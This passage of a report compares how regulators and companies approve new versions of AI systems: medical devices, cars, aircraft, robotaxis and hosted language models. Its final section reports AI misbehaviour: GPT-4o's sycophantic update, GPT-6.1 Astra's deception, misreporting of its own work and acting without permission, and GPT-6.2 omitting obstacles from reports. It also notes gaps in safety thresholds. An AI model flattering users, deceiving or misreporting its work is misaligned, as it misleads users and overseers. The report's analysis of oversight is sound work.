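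By any of these counts, most manufacturers still don't use a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that, without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements.

The public can see only part of what the FDA approves. In 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, the published information covered all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include both, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but hospitals can't check whether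 they do.

These studies count plans and assess their documentation. They do not measure whether updates made under a plan have helped or harmed patients.

### Writing the acceptance criteria

The FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor gives the acceptable loss of sensitivity as a placeholder, z%. A critic could say that this omits the hardest part. The manufacturer has to choose the number, the measures and the groups of patients before it has seen the new model, and the quality of the plan depends on those choices.

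If a plan for SMIRK had applied only the system's average limit on missed pedestrians, SMIRK's makers could have added the anomaly detector even though the system then missed the road worker more often. The plan would have had no limit for that problem because nobody had expected it.

Strict criteria also need a lot of data. Suppose two versions are equally good but disagree on a share d of the cases, and the plan allows a loss of at most m. For an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the usual 5% level, the manufacturer needs about

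n = 6.2 d / m²

cases. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on five of the 83 patients with the disease, or 6%. A margin of 10 points therefore requires about 37 such patients, and a margin of three points about 415, five times as many as the study had. A separate three-point limit for each of several subgroups would require that many patients in every one of them. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to ask for wide margins and few subgroups.

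Defenders of plans can reply that a reviewer who judges each update separately must also decide how much loss is acceptable and for whom. Deciding in advance prevents the manufacturer from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance for particular groups once the update is in use, so problems that the criteria missed may still be found.

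This reply is convincing about honesty but less so about surprises, because a reviewer who sees the finished model can ask a question that nobody had thought of when the list of tests was fixed. A plan could partly make up for this by requiring people to examine every negative flip before release, and to stop the update if the flips have a common cause, even when it meets every numerical limit. For Fibresolve, this would have meant examining two patients.

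### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

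A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning the retraining in the first assessment or by showing that unplanned retraining did not affect compliance. Showing that compliance is unaffected is hard, because the requirements include accuracy and robustness, which retraining can easily change. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 explicitly states that changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

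This resembles the FDA's plan but involves much less outside review. For most high-risk systems that are not part of another regulated product, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It therefore also decides whether its own description of future changes is good enough, and the authorities normally review that description only afterwards. The Act does not prescribe a protocol with acceptance criteria in the detail that the FDA recommends.

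None of this applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to put off large updates. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own regulators and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

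### UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs an authority's approval, called type approval, before it can sell a model of vehicle. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates to approved vehicles, mainly by regulating the carmaker's update process. The carmaker must run a software update management system, which the authority audits and certifies for up to three years.

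Before each update, the carmaker has to:

1. identify the vehicles that will receive it and check that it works with their other hardware and software;
2. assess whether it affects safety or any function covered by the type approval;
3. ask the authority to extend the approval, or grant a new one, if it does;
4. make sure that a vehicle can return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if the installation fails.

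If an update doesn't affect the approval, the carmaker can release it and keep the records for inspection. An identification number links the software in each vehicle to the approval that covers it.

Regulation 156 has no separate test for learned models, so the decision depends mostly on the second step. For automatic emergency braking, approval depends largely on track tests with dummy cars and pedestrians. A retrained detector could pass all of these tests but be worse at detecting road workers, and the carmaker would have to find the difference in its own assessment. ISO/PAS 8800 could guide that assessment, but it is voluntary.

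Automated driving needs more than track tests, because a system that drives itself meets far more situations than those tests can cover. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation that relies on a safety case, an audit of the developer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use.

### Retrained models in aircraft

European and American aviation law classifies changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Companies with the right approval can often handle minor changes themselves, but a major change needs the authority's approval and evidence that the aircraft still meets its requirements.

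Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a special category for retrained models. Retraining a model that only sorts maintenance photographs might qualify as a minor change. If a pilot or autopilot relies on a model to detect other aircraft, it would be hard to argue that new weights have no appreciable effect on reliability.

EASA's proposed W-shaped process covers the initial development of a learned component. It runs alongside the V-model and adds steps for managing data, training the model and checking that it works on new inputs. Developers can go back and retrain during development, but *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) points out that the process lacks a phase for operation, when most reasons to retrain appear. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean tried the process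 on visual landing guidance and on detecting other aircraft, but neither of their two reports dealt with changes after certification.

The same paper proposes adding in-service monitoring, so that flight results can lead to a new round of requirements, data and training. It also reports the criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. If so, developers would have the same difficulty after every retraining.

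In March 2025, a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) was still writing a standard for a machine-learning development process that authorities could accept as a route to certification. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models with fixed weights from those that learn in use. A retrained model is in the first group if its weights stay fixed between releases.

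### One detector under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer retrains a detector on 5% more data of the same kind, without changing its purpose. The detector might find lesions in medical scans, people in a road tunnel, pedestrians in front of a car, or other aircraft in the sky.

| Rules | Who decides | Evidence | Wait for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a plan | The manufacturer, within the plan | The plan's tests against the original and latest versions | None |
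| FDA, without a plan | The manufacturer judges whether the change is significant, and the FDA decides if it is | A new submission with test results | The FDA's goal for a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act (tunnel) | Usually the provider | Technical documentation, and a new assessment if the change is substantial | Usually none |
| UN Regulation 156 (car) | The carmaker first, then the authority if the change affects the approval | An impact assessment, and new approval tests if needed | None, or the time to extend the approval |
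| Aviation law (aircraft) | Probably the authority, as for a major change | Data showing that the aircraft still meets its requirements | Depends on the project |

Under these rules, whether a change needs a new approval depends on what it affects or whether somebody planned it. None of the rules limits how much training data may change, so the figure of 5% makes no difference. This is sensible, since even a new random seed can change several percent of a model's answers.

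Suppose the new detector is better on average but worse for one small group of cases. With an FDA plan, the manufacturer could release it immediately unless the plan set a limit for that group. The tunnel operator's supplier could do the same under the AI Act if it had planned the retraining, and no outsider would have reviewed its plan. The carmaker could release it if its own assessment found no effect on the approval. Of these regulators, an aviation authority would be the most likely to examine the new version before release, but it has no agreed method for judging what retraining has changed.

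In the United States, the carmaker would not need approval for either version. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts mainly after a defect appears.

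## How do self-driving operators approve and release a new version?

In the United States, new driving software needs no federal approval. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies instead on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. States add their own permits, which vary widely, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). The operator therefore makes the main safety decision about each new version.

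Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published its criteria for approving a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies them before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new types of vehicle, and that no self-driving company had previously shared this much detail about its safety process.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, explains the criteria for approving a release. Each review covers one candidate release on a particular vehicle, for stated driving conditions, locations and fleet size.

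| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and whether the safeguards work |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Tests for each requirement, and the risk from any requirement that has not passed |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a model of an attentive human driver |
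| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the car breaks selected rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries, including how often new ones turn up |
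| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether the company resolves them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend the service |

Some release criteria combine results from many scenarios, which can hide a regression. In the collision-avoidance tests, reviewers grade scenarios in groups, and each scenario counts for or against the software depending on whether it did better or worse than a model of an attentive human driver. Suppose the old version did better in 20 scenarios of a group and worse in 5, while the new one does better in 30 and worse in 10. If the score is a simple difference, it rises from 15 to 20, although the new version does worse than the human model in twice as many scenarios. The reviews of serious injuries and vulnerable road users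 may catch such a problem, because they also include people examining individual events.

### Who approves a release

A Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation begins. The expert responsible for each evaluation method then writes a report on the candidate version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release in the past.

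The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, limit the fleet's total miles, allow more of those miles in one city than another, and set a schedule for moving cars to the new version.

A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. This gives some protection against engineers approving their own work, but everyone involved works for the company.

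### Evidence from earlier releases

Waymo combines tests of the candidate version with data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much it relies on the older data can depend on how much the software has changed. Favarò and colleagues give no criterion for when old data is still relevant, so the decision seems to rest on expert judgement.

They do require a comparison between releases. Reviewers check whether predicted collisions have risen or fallen since earlier versions and link any change to known engineering changes. They also receive what Waymo calls a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether a change improved performance as intended. This report informs the decision but is not one of the twelve criteria. As described, neither comparison includes a count of negative flips.

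The paper omits numerical targets because Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. It also gives no results for any particular release. Readers therefore can't tell how many candidates fail the review, how large a regression Waymo would accept, or how many miles a new version must drive before it reaches the whole fleet.

### What other companies have published

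Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has put its safety-case framework online. Gatik, which operates delivery trucks, has described how it will have its safety case assessed. Favarò and colleagues argue that such documents left open how a company turns a safety case into a release decision, and their paper tries to fill that gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites two other public sources, a 2025 safety report from Aurora and a video about how Tesla tests its driving software.

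*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), by BMW engineers, describes the development and release of a more limited system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers chose their examples for clarity and warn that the numbers may not be realistic, so the paper does not provide the missing targets either.

The most useful comparison between Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators such as Baidu would be how many faults each finds before and after release. Waymo's paper doesn't give these figures, even for Waymo.

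### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Companies that follow UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, are expected to keep checking a safety case after release. They use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case may be false. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes two types. Lagging indicators measure harm or near-harm on the road, such as crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators measure problems that could cause harm later, such as sensor faults or missed detections, and engineers can often collect them in simulation.

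For the claim that a car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out, a lagging indicator would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses. A leading indicator would be how often the software wrongly classifies the car as blocking the bus. That rate could rise in tests before any car drove past a real bus.

Wagner and Carlan accept that companies have too little road data at launch to be confident about lagging indicators. They suggest an approach they call positive trust balance, which relies on testing, careful engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture. They warn companies against setting low initial standards in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. Their employer, Edge Case Research, advises self-driving companies, and their paper does not test how the framework affects safety.

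### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a car runs the new version alongside the software that is driving it. The new version receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but its commands do not control the car. Engineers then examine the moments when its choices differed from those of the current version or a human driver.

Like log replay, this can reveal missed pedestrians and odd braking decisions without putting anyone at risk. It also exposes the software to new situations and can show whether the car's own computer is fast enough. But, as with log replay, it can't show how other drivers would respond to the new version or reveal mistakes that both versions make.

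### Closed-course tests

On a closed course, the new version controls a real car among dummies, professional drivers and staged obstacles. This tests things that shadow mode does not, such as whether the car can stop on a wet road. Engineers can repeat the same encounter with the old and new versions.

Engineers can test far fewer situations on a track than a car would meet in a city, and somebody has to think of each one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers get more use out of track tests by using the recordings in simulations. They can then compare the simulated result with what the same software did on the track.

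### Staged release

A staged release starts with a few cars and tests the complete system with real passengers and traffic, including situations that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo also uses it to check whether the cars perform as the pre-release tests predicted.

Its main weakness is that a small group of cars sees few rare events. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and each drives 150 miles a day. If a fault appears on average once in N miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−m/N). For one week of driving, the chances are:

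| Cars with the new version | Fault once in 100,000 miles | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 (10%) | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| 3,000 (all) | almost 100% | 96% | 27% |

A fault that occurs once in a million miles would probably not appear during a week at each of the first two stages, but would be expected about three times in the first week with the whole fleet. Staging limits how many people a common fault can affect, but the full release is still the first real test for rarer faults. Early stages can also miss faults that depend on the season, since cars trying out a new version in July will meet few school buses.

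### Stopping rules and rollback

A staged release also needs a rule for stopping it. Suppose a group of cars commits an average of one traffic violation a week with the old version. If engineers halt the release after any week with three or more violations, a new version with the same violation rate has an 8% chance of being halted in a given week and a 57% chance over ten weeks. Raising the threshold to four reduces the ten-week figure to 17%, but a version that commits three times as many violations would then have a 65% chance of avoiding a halt in any given week.

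Waymo's field-safety criterion allows a partial or complete suspension of service, depending on the extent and severity of the possible harm. Favarò and colleagues do not say how many events would trigger a suspension.

Rolling cars back to an earlier version can quickly end the harm from a regression if that version still works with the current hardware and maps. But rollback also removes any safety improvements in the new version, and it can't fix a fault that both versions share. Engineers must also detect the problem before they can roll back.

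### Tesla's withdrawn release of October 2021

Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) shows how quickly a rollback can work. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to customers in its early-access programme for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The recall covers 11,728 cars.

The release broke communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. Neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran less consistently, and the software could calculate wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason, which SMIRK's developers call ghost braking. Tesla attributes the fault to the communication failure rather than to new weights, so testing the networks on stored images could easily have missed it.

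Tesla's filing does not describe the tests before release. A chime and a message whenever a car braked falsely helped customers find the fault the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it returned the software to an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic braking, or did both. By evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault. They tested a corrected version overnight, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday.

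Tesla received 39 reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes. The quick response left drivers whose automatic braking was off without its protection in real emergencies. The early-access programme limited the fault to a small part of Tesla's fleet, but customers discovered it while driving on public roads.

### Waymo's school-bus regression

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block school buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software wrongly treated them as blocking the bus, and they drove on while children could still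 be crossing.

The rule about blocking buses had not changed, but it had become dangerous because another part of the software now gave it different predictions. An impact analysis could have found this only if someone had linked the prediction method to that rule, and the rule to the claim that cars stay stopped for school buses. The filing does not list the tests Waymo ran before the release, so outsiders can't tell whether any included a long wait beside a bus.

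Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known violation, which happened on 22 September, 33 days after the release date. In October, engineers investigated a rise in illegal passes and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car that failed to stay stopped for a bus.

This fault would have been hard to catch in a staged release. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If the full fleet has 5,000 encounters a week and the fault affects one in 500, the fault would appear about ten times a week across the fleet. A first stage with 1% of the cars would have 50 encounters a week and about a 10% chance of the fault appearing that week.

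Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall filing does not mention going back to the software from before August. It attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault and reports no collisions. Waymo did not decide to file the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, until 2 December, when every car already had the new software. In the meantime, an NHTSA official had asked in an email, published as Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether the company had a fix and planned a recall.

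### Violations after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company's software updates. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five such incidents in November, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo was still installing it in stages for much of the month. The staged installation does not explain a pass on 19 December, described in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, or further passes in January and March 2026.

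At least one of these had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure, because the car had stopped correctly and the worker made the mistake.

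In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's 2025 correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, but nearly a year had passed since the correction, so more incidents could have occurred after the correction even if each encounter had become safer. To settle the matter, investigators need the number of illegal passes per encounter for each version and the cause of each pass.

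### Faults with no good version to return to

Rollback would not have helped with two of Waymo's recalls in 2026, because both cover software going back to March 2022. In April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where they might encounter floods on faster roads while it worked on new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

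The other recall concerned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving after six incidents in Phoenix in April, then introduced measures meant to make its cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and installed new software in June, as it reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

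The problem, or a similar one, recurred. In November, California barred Waymo from its motorways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using motorways nationwide. It also filed a new recall over closed lanes and was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Narrowing the operational domain protects people while engineers work on a fix, but the company needs good evidence before widening it again.

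### The dispute over testing on the public

The ethical objection to staged release is that it exposes people who never agreed to take part and, unlike passengers, can't opt out, such as children crossing in front of a school bus. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. The district's lawyer wrote that the company could not "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix". The district said Waymo refused.

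Another objection to staged release is statistical. A short first stage can rule out only frequent failures, so each later stage also tests the software on the public. The next version may then make the results out of date.

Waymo mainly argues that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer said in a statement that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). He also told CBS News that the cars performed better than people around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If the cars are safer overall, taking them off the road could lead to more injuries.

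This is a serious argument for keeping the service running, but a weaker one for leaving a known fault in place. The pedestrian figure covers all kinds of driving and may include many software versions. The 10,000 violations come from a whole city's drivers, who encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter, which Waymo's statements don't include.

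Waymo also had options between continuing as before and shutting down. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars. He also asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it knows its software is breaking traffic law. Waymo's published criteria do not explain why it restricted driving within a day of one car entering floodwater but, according to the district, would not pause for a few hours on school days after 19 recorded passes of school buses.

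## How are successive versions of large language models compared?

People ask the same large language model for recipes, legal advice and computer code, so companies that offer these models over the internet can't describe their conditions of use as closely as Waymo can describe the roads and weather in which a new version will drive. These hosted models have no fixed operational domain, so any set of tests covers only a small sample of what they do.

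New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its system cards, the documents in which the company reports its safety tests. Between 3 September and 23 November 2026, OpenAI released or updated models on at least six dates, about once every 16 days. These releases covered several models, so no single product changed that often.

Many customers build products on a model that another company can change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such changes may come without notice, which undermines the usual assumption that an approved configuration won't change. Providers often let customers keep an old version for a while, but eventually withdraw it. These customers can't use a method such as MUSCLE to reduce the damage from an update, because it needs access to the model's weights.

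Customers moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may have to revise their prompts. OpenAI described the older model's answers as detailed and formatted, and the newer model's as concise by default. It therefore suggested that developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. A product that keeps this instruction may now give answers that are too short. The new model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation, which could stall an unattended task.

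### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to two versions of GPT-4, after users had complained for months that ChatGPT was getting worse. In the first edition of their paper, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a program that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried composite numbers as well. They argued that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite", and that neither could do the task.

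A later edition of the paper added 500 composite numbers to the test. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about what a program would score by always answering "composite". The decline was therefore real, but much smaller than first reported.

The June version had also largely stopped working through the problem before answering, although the instructions asked it to. Its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. On programming tasks, it began to put formatting marks around its code, and the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June code did better than the March code. The marks would still have broken a customer's product if its software ran the answers directly.

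### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each one and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high scores. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

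Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests concerned mainly with malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. The automated tests of behaviour looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk, so the testers had no measurement to support their doubts. OpenAI released the model because of the positive reaction in the trial.

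The trial was a weak check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, regardless of how it gets them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

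The company then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates. It had expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. Its account doesn't include a measure of either version's sycophancy, so outsiders can't judge how large a change the tests missed.

### Faults in models that nobody had retrained

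A hosted model can get worse even if its weights stay the same, because its answers also depend on the servers and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate infrastructure faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
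| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Lost tokens | New code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates programs for the chips | The model sometimes could not choose the most probable token |

The third fault involved a dependency that nobody had recorded. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different problem, and it also hid the compiler fault. In August they corrected what they believed was the root cause of that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault. The symptoms then varied with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

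Anthropic used benchmarks, safety tests and a first release to a small group, but these did not reveal the problems users were reporting. Chance variation in test scores helps to explain why. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if all of those answers were wrong. In the worst hour, the score could have fallen by almost 13 points, but only in a test that went through the live system. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests there continuously.

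The misrouting also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people received many bad answers. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%. The same model, with the same version number, could therefore perform differently depending on where a customer had bought access.

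### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe.

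The new version was better in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to exceed its instructions. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The reports do not name the evaluations or give scores.

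This decision looks like the kind OpenAI promised after the sycophancy episode, because a decline in behaviour outweighed gains elsewhere. This time OpenAI had test results as well as testers' impressions.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 to put stronger safeguards in place. The new model's system card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its own work poorly. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was much better in this respect or whether OpenAI accepted a smaller decline.

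### When does a new version need new safety tests?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets out the company's rules for the most serious risks. It covers every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. The last condition is partly circular, because somebody has to test an update to know whether its gains are unexpectedly large.

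The framework tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the highest threshold is Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra all meet this threshold. OpenAI has no higher one, as thezvi notes, so a further rise in this ability can't cross a threshold.

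From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment of a model if its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold in risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies on Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months instead of these thresholds.

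The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to models that may pose systemic risks, which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers choose when to run lighter tests, for instance at set levels of computing power or stages of development. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

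The code also allows a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick capability tests, within a negligible margin, and have no known differences that could increase the risk. A model that is equally capable but more deceptive would meet the first condition, and would fail the second only if the developer already knew about the deception.

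California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

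| Rules | What triggers new work | Changes that may escape |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model, a significant change in how OpenAI offers it, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Worse behaviour in an update that is no more capable |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 to 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Small updates between these points |
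| Anthropic's current policy | A Risk Report every three to six months | Problems that appear and disappear between reports |
| EU code | Points the developer sets, or a change that undermines its case | Changes whose importance the developer doesn't recognise |
| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Changes the developer considers minor |

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on three million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or one five-millionth of the EU threshold. Fine-tuning on this scale can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to misbehaviour elsewhere.

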